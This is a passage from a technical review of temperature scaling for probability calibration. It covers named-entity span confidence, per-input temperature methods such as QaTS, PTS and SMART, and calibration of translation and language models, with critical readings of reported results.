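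One of the restaurant questions was "do you have listings of diners in the area". The model labelled "in the area" as a location, while the annotators had marked only "area". The product gave the model's answer a confidence of 0.87. The other method gave it 0.63, because only two of the five outputs contained exactly that span. Considering alternative outputs takes into account uncertainty about a span's boundaries, which the probabilities of a single output can miss. A temperature based on length would give this span the same correction as every other three-word span with the same confidence, whether or not its boundaries were in doubt.

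### Span length as a calibration feature

Jagannatha and Yu come closest to testing a length-dependent temperature for names. They trained a set of decision trees to predict whether each span found by a BERT recogniser was correct. Their inputs were the geometric mean of the word probabilities, averaged over ten runs with dropout, and a measure of how much the runs varied. One version also included the number of words in the span. Such trees can approximate a separate temperature for each length, along with many other corrections.

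They ran each version five times on CoNLL news articles and on MADE 1.0, a collection of electronic health records. In some versions, the trees learned from the spans in the three most likely taggings of each sentence and also received the rank of the tagging. The table gives ECE in percent, with the standard deviation over the five runs:

| Version | News | Health records |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.68 | 5.59 |
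| Best tagging, without length | 2.43 ± 0.36 | 3.05 ± 0.17 |
| Best tagging, with length | 2.24 ± 0.14 | 2.92 ± 0.24 |
| Three taggings, without length | 2.01 ± 0.33 | 2.34 ± 0.15 |
| Three taggings, with length | 1.91 ± 0.29 | 2.12 ± 0.24 |

Adding length lowered the ECE in all four comparisons, but only by 0.10 to 0.22 percentage points, about the size of the variation between runs. Platt scaling of the geometric mean without length gave most of the improvement over no correction. Its ECE was 2.00% on the news articles when fitted to the best tagging, and 2.14% on the health records when fitted to three taggings. These results are practically as good as the best in the table, although no single setting achieved both.

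Jagannatha and Yu also used the corrected confidence to choose between competing spans. In a cricket report, the recogniser scored "off-spinner Such" slightly above the correct name, "Such", and the correction reversed the order. Over the whole news dataset, choosing spans this way raised F1 from 89.45 to 89.78, but F1 still reached 89.73 without the length feature.

Length may still matter to span confidence even though the effect was small. The geometric mean already adjusts for length by taking the $L$-th root, so the experiment measured only what length adds after that adjustment. An improvement for long names could also barely change ECE over all spans, because most names in news articles have only one or two words.

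How the temperature should change with length depends on how the recogniser combines its word probabilities. Suppose every word has a probability of 0.98, and one-word names are right 95% of the time. Their log-odds must fall from 3.89 to 2.94, so their temperature is 1.32. The temperature for ten-word names then depends on how often they are right:

| Ten-word names that are right | Temperature with the product | Temperature with the geometric mean |
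|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.77 | 4.59 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 1.77 |

If 90% of names are right and the recogniser multiplies its word probabilities, long names need a lower temperature than short ones. With a positive $\lambda$, RegLER's formula can't give long names a lower temperature or produce any temperature below 1. A post-hoc version should therefore replace the formula's fixed 1 with a fitted number and fit $\lambda$ without restricting its sign.

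Long names are also scarce. If 2% of the 5,000 predicted spans in a calibration set have eight or more words, only 100 spans are that long. If 70 of those are correct, the true accuracy at that length could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 79%. A formula with two parameters can use data from shorter names to help estimate the temperature for long ones, but checking whether it fits the long ones would still take several hundred more labeled long names.

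## Temperature predicted separately for each input

Many methods compute a temperature for each input from the classifier's confidence, its logits or the features inside the network. These methods can handle the many inputs, such as photographs, that have no length on which to base a temperature. The developer uses the calibration set to fit a function that turns these values into a temperature, then divides each new input's logits by that temperature.

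Like a global temperature, a temperature predicted for each input does not change the predicted class as long as it is positive, but it can change confidence in ways that no single temperature could.

### Temperatures based on confidence or entropy

In 2022, Frenkel and Goldberger proposed setting the temperature according to the classifier's confidence. This might help if, for example, a two-class classifier is right on 60% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.6, 80% of those with confidence 0.9 and 98% of those with confidence 0.99. Correcting the three groups requires temperatures of 1, 1.59 and 1.18 respectively, which a function of confidence can provide but a single temperature cannot.

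With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, so a temperature computed from that gap maps each old confidence to a new one, much like isotonic regression.

Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, use the rank of the confidence instead of its value. Their method, QaTS, computes $q$, the share of calibration examples whose confidence is no higher than that of the new input, and sets

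$$T = a(1 - q) + b$$

Both $a$ and $b$ must be positive, and the developer fits them by minimising the NLL. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 1.1$, the temperature falls from about 1.9 for the least confident inputs to 1.5 at the median and 1.1 for the most confident.

Because the QaTS temperature always falls as confidence rises, the method can't produce the pattern of 1, 1.59 and 1.18 in the example above. With two classes, it also can't change how inputs rank by confidence, since inputs with larger logit gaps get smaller temperatures.

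With many classes, inputs with the same confidence can need very different temperatures. Suppose one input has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes, and another has 0.6 for one class and 0.01 for each of 40 others. A temperature of 2 lowers the first confidence to 0.55 but the second to 0.16. Lowering the second to 0.55 would require a temperature of about 1.05.

These inputs differ in entropy (0.67 for the first and 2.15 for the second). Balanya, Maroñas and Ramos (2022) base the temperature on entropy in *Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Robust Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*. They found that more complex predictors did better with plenty of calibration data but tended to fail when data were scarce. They proposed the entropy-based temperature as a simpler method that would work better with little data.

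### Ten logits or one gap

Parameterized temperature scaling (PTS), which Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021) introduced in *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, uses several logits. It works as follows:

1. Sort the logits from highest to lowest and keep the top ten.
2. Feed them into a small neural network with two hidden layers of five units each. The output is the temperature. The network has 55 + 30 + 6 = 91 parameters.
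3. Divide all the input's logits by this temperature and apply the softmax.
4. Compute the squared difference between the probabilities and the true label, summed over the classes, and adjust the network to reduce it.

The loss in step 4 is the Brier score. Because the scores are sorted, the network receives their values but not which classes they belong to. For every classifier, Tomani and colleagues trained the network for 100,000 steps with batches of 1,000 examples.

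SMART is a contrasting method from Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*. (The first author is not the Guo who named temperature scaling.) It uses only the margin $m$, the gap between the two highest logits:

1. Subtract the second-highest logit from the highest.
2. Feed the result into a network with one hidden layer of 16 units, which produces a number $u(m)$. The network has 49 parameters, however many classes there are.
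3. Compute the temperature as $T = \log(1 + e^{u(m)}) + 0.1$, which is always positive.
4. Scale the logits, compute a smoothed version of ECE, and adjust the network to reduce it.

Ordinary ECE is hard to minimise directly because it jumps when a prediction crosses the edge of a bin. The smoothed version divides each prediction among 15 overlapping bins, giving more weight to the nearest ones, and replaces the absolute value with a function that is smooth at zero.

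As an illustration, suppose the fitted network gives $u(m) = 1.5 - 0.3m$ over the relevant range:

| Logits | Margin | Confidence before | Temperature | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 3 | 0.947 | 1.14 | 0.923 |
| 6, 3, 3 | 3 | 0.909 | 1.14 | 0.875 |
| 6, 5, −2 | 1 | 0.731 | 1.56 | 0.652 |

All three inputs keep their predicted class. SMART has to give the first two the same temperature because their margins are equal. PTS also receives the third logit, so it could give the second input a temperature of 1.6, for example, which would lower its confidence to 0.77.

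PTS preserves the predicted class only if its network outputs positive temperatures, and the published formula doesn't guarantee this. When Guo, Tao and colleagues ran PTS on heavily corrupted photographs, the accuracy of one vision transformer fell from 37.8% to 24.6%. A positive temperature can't change the accuracy, so either the implementation or the reported figure must be wrong. Developers who use PTS can add a final step like SMART's to keep the temperature positive.

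### Does the margin determine the right temperature?

Guo, Tao and colleagues support their choice of the margin with a proof. Suppose we want a particular confidence $\hat p$ above 0.5 for an input with $K$ classes, and write $S = 1/\hat p - 1$. The temperature that produces this confidence must satisfy

$$\frac{m}{\log((K-1)/S)} \le T \le \frac{m}{\log(1/S)}$$

For a target confidence of 0.8, ten classes and a margin of 2 between the two highest logits, the temperature must lie between 0.56 and 1.44. The highest logit alone gives no such limits.

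This interval gets wider as the margin $m$ grows, because both ends are proportional to $m$. The paper incorrectly states that it gets narrower. A margin of 4 gives limits of 1.12 and 2.89.

More importantly, the proof shows which temperatures turn a given margin into a target confidence such as 0.8, but not whether that target is right. The margin can help set the right target only if it helps predict errors among inputs with equal confidence.

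Guo, Tao and colleagues offer some evidence of this. They grouped ImageNet predictions from a vision transformer by margin and found that the groups had different calibration errors at similar confidences. Groups with larger margins tended to be more underconfident.

### Features from inside the network

Joy and colleagues compute the temperature from the classifier's features, the numbers it calculates just before the logits. Two inputs can have the same logits but different features, so this method can assign different temperatures to inputs that PTS and SMART must treat alike.

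Joy and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it, on the features of the calibration examples. Each class has its own normal distribution in the compressed space. For a new input, the method calculates how likely its compressed features are under each class's distribution, and a small network turns these values into a temperature. The two networks are trained together, using the autoencoder's objective plus the NLL of the scaled probabilities. Training took less than a minute on most datasets.

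The idea is that unusual inputs lie far from the centre of every class and are more often misclassified. In plots for two CIFAR-10 classes, cats and dogs, the wrong predictions were mostly far from the centres.

Joy and colleagues explain why learning the temperature while training the classifier is likely to fail. A classifier eventually gets nearly all its training examples right, so the temperature would keep falling, as it does when a calibration set contains no errors.

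For wrong predictions, they argue that the loss favours a very high temperature. This is often true, but not if the correct class is a close second. With logits of 4, 3 and −5 and the second class correct, that class's probability is 0.27 at $T = 1$, peaks at about 0.41 near $T = 4$, and falls towards 0.33 at higher temperatures.

Joy and colleagues tested their method with ResNet-50 and WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They report lower ECE on ordinary and shifted images, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues' simpler correction did about as well on datasets with balanced classes.

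Temperature can also vary within a single input. *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020) considers classifiers that label every pixel, and compares one temperature for all images, one for each image and one for each pixel. Each option includes the previous one as a special case. The best temperatures for each pixel therefore can't give a higher NLL than the other two options on the data used to choose them, but they won't necessarily do better on new images.

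### Results on ordinary images

Tomani and colleagues tested PTS on nine combinations of dataset and network. They used 5,000 calibration images and 10,000 test images for CIFAR, and 12,500 and 37,500 for ImageNet. Besides a global temperature, they tried ensemble temperature scaling, which takes a weighted average of the probabilities at three temperatures: a fitted one, 1 and infinity. The table gives ECE in percent, with 10 bins:

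| Dataset and network | Before | Global | Ensemble | PTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 7.54 | 1.71 | 1.28 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 12.96 | 3.64 | 2.11 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 6.26 | 1.85 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 6.39 | 2.17 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 2.98 | 5.91 | 2.94 | 1.43 |

PTS clearly beat a global temperature, but on several ImageNet networks it barely beat the ensemble, which has only four parameters. Tomani and colleagues write that PTS had the lowest ECE in every case, but in their results for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, a combination of temperature scaling and isotonic regression had an ECE of 0.77%, compared with 0.84% for PTS. That combination can change the predicted class, which PTS is designed not to do.

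A linear version of PTS with the same number of parameters had an average ECE of 1.36% on ImageNet, compared with 1.28% for the original, so most of the benefit did not depend on a complicated relation between logits and temperature.

Guo, Tao and colleagues provide an independent test of PTS. In their experiments it had a lower ECE than a global temperature in 25 of 26 combinations of dataset and network. These are some of their results, averaged over five runs, with 15 bins:

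| Dataset and network | Before | Global | Splines | PTS | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.53 | 5.61 | 3.48 | 1.96 | 1.37 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.65 | 2.17 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 5.05 | 3.91 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 5.62 | 3.60 | 0.91 | 1.23 | 0.48 |

Splines beat PTS on all six networks tested on ordinary ImageNet, although they correct confidence with a curve and don't predict a temperature from ten logits as PTS does.

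By contrast, Zhan and Shen's logit-based temperature lowered the ECE on CIFAR-100 by only 0.12 points compared with a global temperature, while PTS lowered it by 3.65 points in the table above. The ranking of the methods therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers implement and train them.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that QaTS reduced the ECE of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 to 2.56%, compared with 5.32% for a global temperature and 3.08% for isotonic regression. On ImageNet, the ECE was 1.58% with QaTS, 2.26% with a global temperature and 2.72% with isotonic regression. They did not compare QaTS with PTS or SMART. Their comparison includes a method called AdaTS, but they describe it as averaging predictions over altered copies of each image, which is different from the method by Joy and colleagues that is often called AdaTS.

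### The effect of the loss

SMART differs from ordinary temperature scaling in two ways: its temperature depends on the margin, and it minimises smoothed ECE instead of NLL. Guo, Tao and colleagues separated these effects by training three methods with several losses. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the ECE in percent was:

| Loss minimised | Global temperature | PTS | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
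| NLL | 3.73 | 5.69 | 3.62 |
| Brier score | 3.11 | 2.57 | 0.80 |
| Smoothed ECE | 3.08 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

With NLL, using the margin lowered the ECE by only 0.11 points, and PTS did worse than no correction. With smoothed ECE, both methods did far better than a global temperature. The loss mattered less on a ResNet-50, where SMART's ECE was 0.93% with NLL and 0.52% with smoothed ECE, compared with about 2% for a global temperature with either loss.

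The researchers replaced the margin in SMART's network with other inputs. On ViT-B/16, ECE was 0.48% with the margin, 0.75% with confidence alone and 0.90% with entropy, compared with 3.60% for ordinary temperature scaling. Most of the improvement on this classifier therefore came from combining a flexible temperature with a suitable loss, and the choice of input mattered less.

Guo, Tao and colleagues argue that NLL is the wrong loss because lowering it can make calibration worse. They prove that this can happen, and they also observed it when they trained SMART's network with NLL on another vision transformer. The NLL kept falling for 80 passes through the data, but the ECE started to rise after 30 and ended 8% higher than it was then.

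The conflict arises because one temperature changes the probabilities of all the classes. With two classes and unlimited data, choosing the temperature at each margin to minimise NLL makes confidence equal to accuracy there, as long as the classifier does better than chance at that margin. With 1,000 classes, NLL also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other 999, and the best temperature for that division may not give the right confidence in the predicted class. Someone who uses only the confidence may prefer SMART's loss, but a doctor who also considers the second and third diagnoses has reason to prefer NLL.

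But minimising ECE can also reward the constant confidence described earlier, and SMART's network can come close to producing it. With two classes and 80% accuracy, a temperature of

$$T(m) = \frac{m}{\log(0.8/0.2)}$$

gives every input a confidence of 0.8. A margin of 4 gets a temperature of 2.89 and a margin of 1 gets 0.72. SMART's loss can't distinguish this useless solution from a useful one with equally good calibration.

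SMART trained with the Brier score, which penalises discarding information, still had a much lower ECE than a global temperature on ViT-B/16. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't show that the version trained with smoothed ECE has equally useful confidences. Guo, Tao and colleagues treat NLL as a secondary measure and describe SMART as "a reliability-focused recalibrator rather than a universal probability optimizer".

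### How much of the difference is noise

Some of the reported ECEs are so low that sampling noise could account for them. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes half its predictions with confidence 0.98 and spreads the rest evenly between about 0.13 and 0.93, its expected ECE with 15 bins is about 0.9% on 10,000 test images and 0.6% on 25,000.

SMART's ECEs on ordinary ImageNet were between 0.46% and 0.71%, about what a perfectly calibrated model might score from sampling noise alone. The gap between SMART and a global temperature is too large to be explained by this noise, but a difference between 0.5% and 0.6% is weak evidence that one method is better calibrated than another. QaTS's ECEs of 0.29% to 0.51% on CIFAR-10 are also close to what perfect calibration might produce, since the test set has 10,000 images and most predictions have high confidence.

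Tomani and colleagues also report calibration gain, a measure based on splitting a proper score into calibration and refinement. PTS has a smaller advantage on this measure than on ECE. For VGG19 on CIFAR-100, the gain was 1.92 with a global temperature, 2.03 with the ensemble and 2.09 with PTS, although PTS's ECE was less than a quarter of the global temperature's. For MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, PTS had half the ensemble's ECE, but its calibration gain was only 0.38, compared with 0.36 for the ensemble.

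Both results can be true because squared measures give little weight to small errors. Reducing an error from 4 percentage points to 1 lowers its square by only 0.0015, while reducing it from 13 points to 4 lowers the square by 0.0153. Neither Tomani and colleagues nor Chakraborty and colleagues reported NLL or Brier scores on the test sets, so their comparisons can't show how much PTS or QaTS improved the probabilities as a whole.

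### Small calibration sets

Tomani and colleagues answer the concern about overfitting by refitting PTS on smaller parts of the calibration set. The table shows the ECE of the two simpler methods divided by that of PTS, averaged over five ImageNet networks. A value below 1 means that the simpler method did better:

| Calibration images | Global temperature | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
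| 2,500 | 2.12 | 1.11 |
| 5,000 | 2.14 | 1.13 |
| 12,500 | 2.28 | 1.16 |

They conclude that PTS needs about as little data as simpler methods, except when the calibration set is very small. But with 1,250 labelled examples, which is not a small number in fields such as medicine, the ensemble's ECE was less than half that of PTS. This agrees with Balanya and colleagues' warning about complex predictors.

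Guo, Tao and colleagues reply that SMART has few parameters and needs only one input. They write that it remains effective with as few as 50 calibration examples, but also that every method they tested struggled with minimal data. SMART's loss is a particular concern with only 50 examples, because even the perfectly calibrated classifier described above would have an expected ECE of more than 10%. The network could therefore easily fit chance gaps between confidence and accuracy.

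QaTS has only two parameters. Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether more would help by replacing its straight line with up to ten connected segments. For a vision transformer on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, the ECE hardly changed, from 2.26% to 2.25%. On corrupted images it rose from 9.89% to 10.64%, and for a network trained on very unbalanced classes it rose from 8.37% to 8.76%. The researchers attribute the increases to overfitting. The results support their choice of a straight line, but don't test whether a line is the right shape.

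Simpler methods are also quicker to fit. On ImageNet, Guo, Tao and colleagues took 2.4 seconds to fit a global temperature, 23 seconds to fit SMART and about 17 minutes to fit PTS.

### Corrupted images and sketches

A temperature that depends on the input could help under distribution shift if it rises when the classifier is in trouble. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by fitting each method on ordinary CIFAR-100 images and applying it to images with 15 kinds of corruption. For a vision transformer, the average ECE in percent was:

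| Severity | No correction | Global temperature | Isotonic regression | QaTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.66 | 13.85 | 13.78 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 22.55 | 19.92 | 15.63 | 5.42 |
| 5 | 32.96 | 29.27 | 20.55 | 9.89 |

They attribute QaTS's advantage to its use of ranks, which stay the same if a shift lowers every confidence but preserves their order. However, QaTS ranks each new input against the original calibration examples, not against other shifted images, so its temperature is a fixed function of confidence. If blur lowers an image's confidence from 0.9 to 0.7, its rank falls and its temperature rises. This may be why QaTS helps, since blurred images usually need a higher temperature.

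Guo, Tao and colleagues report even better results on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of the ImageNet classes. For a ResNet-50, the ECE was 22.32% without correction, 2.06% with a global temperature and 0.92% with SMART. But on ordinary photographs, a global temperature reduced this network's ECE only from 3.65% to 2.17%. The same temperature is unlikely to have removed 20 points of error on sketches, so a different one was probably used there.

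The researchers probably fitted the temperatures on other sketches. If so, the result shows that SMART works on difficult data, but not that it withstands an unexpected shift. Splines had an ECE of 9.76% on the sketches, which is surprisingly high if they were also fitted on sketches, so the researchers may not have treated all the methods alike.

### A problem with the QaTS comparison

QaTS's largest reported gains come from networks trained on unbalanced classes. In the most unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, where the largest class had 100 times as many training images as the smallest, a vision transformer had an ECE of 52.5%. A global temperature reduced it only to 49.2%, while QaTS reduced it to 8.4%.

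These figures are hard to reconcile with the statement that QaTS minimises NLL. Multiplying $a$ and $b$ by the same number multiplies every temperature by that number, so at the best $a$ and $b$ the NLL on the calibration set must equal the average entropy, as it does at the best global temperature. QaTS approaches a global temperature as $a$ approaches zero, so its best NLL on the calibration set can't be higher than the NLL at the best global temperature. Its average entropy there therefore can't be higher either.

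If both methods were properly fitted to the same examples, the average entropy of the predictions on those examples would therefore be no higher with QaTS than with a global temperature. Yet removing about 40 points of overconfidence would normally raise entropy substantially. A difference between the calibration and test images could explain why a global temperature failed, but not easily why QaTS succeeded.

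Adaptive ECE, which uses bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, also suggests a problem with the baseline. For a ResNet-50 trained on the same unbalanced data, ECE and adaptive ECE were both 48.64% before correction, as expected if the network was overconfident at every level. After temperature scaling, ECE was 44.27% and adaptive ECE was 28.81%. Such a large difference would require substantial underconfidence in some bins, so the two figures may come from different fitted temperatures. Rerunning the comparison with a carefully fitted global temperature, and reporting the NLL, would show how much of the advantage remains.

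## Temperature scaling in language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a fixed vocabulary, often tens of thousands of them. It reads text as a series of tokens and gives every token in the vocabulary a logit. The softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. To write an answer, software repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

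A language model's classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the true class is the token that comes next in a reference text. At a single step, temperature works as it does for an image classifier. But each step depends on the ones before it, and users usually want to know whether the answer is right rather than whether the next token is.

### A setting for varied text and a fitted correction

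Mattei and Loureiro note that language models mostly use temperature as a manual setting. Users choose it by taste, without labelled data, and it makes the text more or less varied by affecting which tokens the software picks. For calibration, minimising a loss on labelled examples gives the temperature, which need not affect the text. The software can write the answer with the original probabilities and divide the stored logits by $T$ only to compute the confidence.

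Changing the sampling temperature does not by itself calibrate a model. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) varied it from 0.2 to 2.0 for a model that answered forecasting questions and stated its confidence in words. Up to about 1.6, accuracy stayed near 37% and average stated confidence near 50%, so the model was overconfident at every setting. Agreement among repeated answers to the same question fell from 66% at the lowest temperature to 30% at the highest. Above 1.6, the model began to produce malformed answers, and accuracy dropped to 33%.

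Even the effect on variety is less simple than it looks. For one prediction, entropy never falls as temperature rises, but Mattei and Loureiro show that this can fail for a text of just two tokens. Their vocabulary has two tokens, 0 and 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 0, the second token is almost certainly 0 as well, since 1 has a probability of only 0.01. After a 1, the second token is 1 with probability 0.51. Scaling each step separately gives these entropies, in natural-log units:

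| Temperature | Probability that the first token is 1 | Entropy of the first token | Average entropy of the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.690 | 0.619 | 0.427 | 1.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.674 | 0.403 | 1.077 |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.692 | 0.361 | 1.053 |
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.693 | 0.381 | 1.074 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.693 | 0.501 | 1.194 |

Between 0.1 and 0.5, the total falls as the temperature rises. At a low temperature the first token is more often 1, and after a 1 the second token is still uncertain. Raising the temperature makes 0 more common as the first token, and after a 0 there is hardly any choice left. (The explanation in the main text of the paper swaps the two cases. The appendix has them the right way round, but gives 0.55 instead of 0.51 for the first probability.)

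This happens because software scales one token at a time. Scaling the probabilities of whole texts would make entropy rise steadily, but it requires a sum over every possible text, which is impossible for a real vocabulary. The two procedures can also favour different texts. In the example, the most likely pair is 0 followed by 0, with probability 0.49. As the temperature approaches zero, scaling whole texts would always produce that pair, while scaling each step produces 1 followed by 1, whose original probability is 0.26. The fall in entropy is small, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether it matters for real language models.

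### From token confidence to answer confidence

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case. The answer is a single token, such as "B", so researchers apply the softmax to only the logits of the permitted letters, which makes the language model an ordinary classifier with four classes. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) did this with the logits of "Yes" and "No" for questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Temperature scaling cannot change which answer ranks first, but higher temperatures lowered both the ECE and the Brier score of Gemma-31B. Qwen2.5-72B was better calibrated to begin with and changed less.

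The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. This product shrinks with length, as it does for names, but answers can be far longer than names. If every token has a probability of 0.98, a sequence of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.13, and one of 286 tokens has a probability of 0.003. Raising the temperature makes the product shrink even faster.

Averaging over the tokens avoids the shrinkage but hides a doubtful token, and it hides it more completely as the answer gets longer. Suppose one token, such as a name or a date, has a probability of 0.40 and every other token has 0.99:

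| Tokens in the answer | Product | Geometric mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 286 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2,403 | about $10^{-11}$ | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the doubtful token decides whether the answer is right, the confidence should be about 0.40 at every length. The product falls far below that, and the averages rise above it as the answer gets longer. The last two lengths are realistic. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) report average responses of 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems and 2,403 on GPQA, a set of expert science questions. One method they tested multiplies a confidence for each token, and it gave all long answers scores close to zero, whether they were right or wrong.

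Sequence probability also measures confidence in one exact wording rather than in the answer. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It is Paris" 0.3 and "The answer is Paris" 0.1, it gives the answer Paris at least 0.9, but no single wording has more than 0.5. One remedy is to sample several answers, group those with the same meaning and use each group's share of the samples as the confidence in that answer. Of the four methods Müller and colleagues compared on 685,000 responses, only this kind of agreement was well calibrated. It needs no temperature correction, but it took ten responses per prompt in their study, and it fails when a model repeats the same mistake.

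Another remedy is to ask the model a question about its long answer that it can answer in one token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability of "true" is then used as the confidence in the whole answer, and developers can apply temperature scaling to it. Calibration was poor when the prompt contained no worked examples and much better when it contained several. In later tests by Müller and colleagues, many models gave probabilities near 1 whether or not the answer was right.

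### Early evidence from translation

In *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, Kumar and Sarawagi (2019) examined the token probabilities of six pretrained translation models. They gave each model the correct preceding words and compared its next-token probabilities with the actual next token in the reference translation. Their version of ECE, which covers all candidate tokens weighted by probability, ranged from 2.9% to 9.8%. Five models were overconfident. The sixth, a transformer trained with label smoothing, was slightly underconfident.

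The worst-calibrated token was usually the marker that ends the translation. In one English–German model, only 60% of the end markers predicted with a confidence of 0.90 to 0.95 were correct. Most models were also worse calibrated when their attention was spread over many source words. For English–Vietnamese, the ECE was 13.0% in those cases and 9.0% otherwise.

Kumar and Sarawagi's correction uses both signals. It lowers the probability of the end marker when the model has not yet attended to much of the source sentence. Then it multiplies each token's logit by an inverse temperature

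$$\frac{1}{T} = g(\text{entropy of the attention weights}) \times h(\text{log-probability of the token})$$

where $g$ and $h$ are tiny neural networks fitted by minimising the NLL. Because $h$ can differ between candidate tokens at the same step, this correction can change which token comes first, unlike a single temperature for the whole step.

The table compares it with a fixed temperature. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human reference, and higher is better. Each cell gives the result without correction, with the fixed temperature and with Kumar and Sarawagi's method:

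| Model | ECE (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese | 9.8, 3.8, 3.5 | 26.2, 26.0, 26.6 |
| English–German, 4 layers | 4.8, 2.7, 2.4 | 26.8, 26.7, 26.8 |
| English–German, 8 layers | 5.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 27.6, 27.4, 27.5 |
| German–English, GNMT design | 3.3, 2.3, 2.2 | 29.9, 30.1, 30.1 |
| German–English, standard design | 3.5, 2.2, 2.0 | 28.8, 28.7, 29.0 |
| English–German, transformer | 2.9, 5.4, 1.7 | 28.3, 28.2, 28.3 |

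For the five older models, the fixed temperature removed nearly as much calibration error as the more elaborate correction, but it almost doubled the transformer's ECE. BLEU fell with a fixed temperature in five of the six models, but only by 0.1 or 0.2. For the transformer, whether BLEU rose or fell depended on how many partial translations the search considered at a time. With ten instead of four, the fixed temperature raised BLEU by 0.2.

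Temperature scaling can change BLEU because translation software, like some text recognisers, compares the probabilities of whole sequences. Kumar and Sarawagi give an example in which the correct translation is "That's awesome". The first word is "That's" with probability 0.6 or "It's" with probability 0.4. "Awesome" follows "That's" with probability 0.6, and "ok" follows "It's" with probability 0.91. The products are 0.360 and 0.364, so the software chooses the wrong translation. If each step has just two options, a temperature of 0.5 changes the products to 0.48 and 0.30, and the software chooses the right translation, although the ranking of words at each step stays the same.

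Better calibration also made wide searches less harmful for the four-layer model. Without correction, its BLEU on development data fell from 23.9 to 23.5 as the search widened from 10 partial translations to 80. With the correction, it fell only to 23.8. The eight-layer model did not benefit. The researchers had also fitted the correction partly on the same development data.

### Models trained on human feedback

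Pretraining teaches a language model to predict ordinary text by minimising NLL over a vast number of tokens. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest pretrained model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests, provided that the question labelled the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse.

Chatbots then usually go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models looked badly miscalibrated after this training, and suggest that it concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. A temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration curves on three tests. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, this temperature lowers the highest to 0.68.

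One temperature worked for three tests, which is encouraging, but Kadavath and colleagues call this a quick experiment. They show only the curves, without an ECE, and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning could cause distortions that no temperature can undo. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) also fitted a high temperature, 3.3, to Gemma 3 12B on geography questions with two options. At that temperature, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.80.

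### A temperature for each token

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that one temperature suits language models poorly. Only a few tokens in an answer carry its facts, while a temperature fitted to all the tokens mostly reflects the rest. Their method, called ATS, predicts a separate temperature for every token:

1. Run the language model on a collection of instructions and good answers, and store its last hidden states (the features from which it computes the logits).
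2. Feed the hidden states into one additional transformer layer, which outputs a number $\tau$ at each position. It can use the current token's features and those of all earlier tokens.
3. Multiply all the logits at that position by $e^\tau$. This is the inverse temperature, and it is always positive, so the tokens keep their order.
4. Compute the loss at each position of the answer and adjust the added layer to reduce it. The language model itself does not change.

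The method resembles the feature-based temperatures for image classifiers, but its loss is unusual. If $y$ is the true token, $K$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p_k$ is the scaled probability of token $k$, the loss is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\log p_y & \text{if the top token is correct} \\ -\dfrac{\alpha}{K}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

When the top token is correct, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. When the top token is wrong, the loss does not depend on which token was correct and is lowest if every token has the same probability. The weight $\alpha$, normally 0.5, sets how much the wrong predictions count.

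A simple case shows how the loss controls confidence. Suppose the top token is correct with probability $a$, and all the other tokens share the remaining probability evenly. The loss is then lowest at a confidence of

$$c = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha(1-a)/K}{(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha(1-a)}$$

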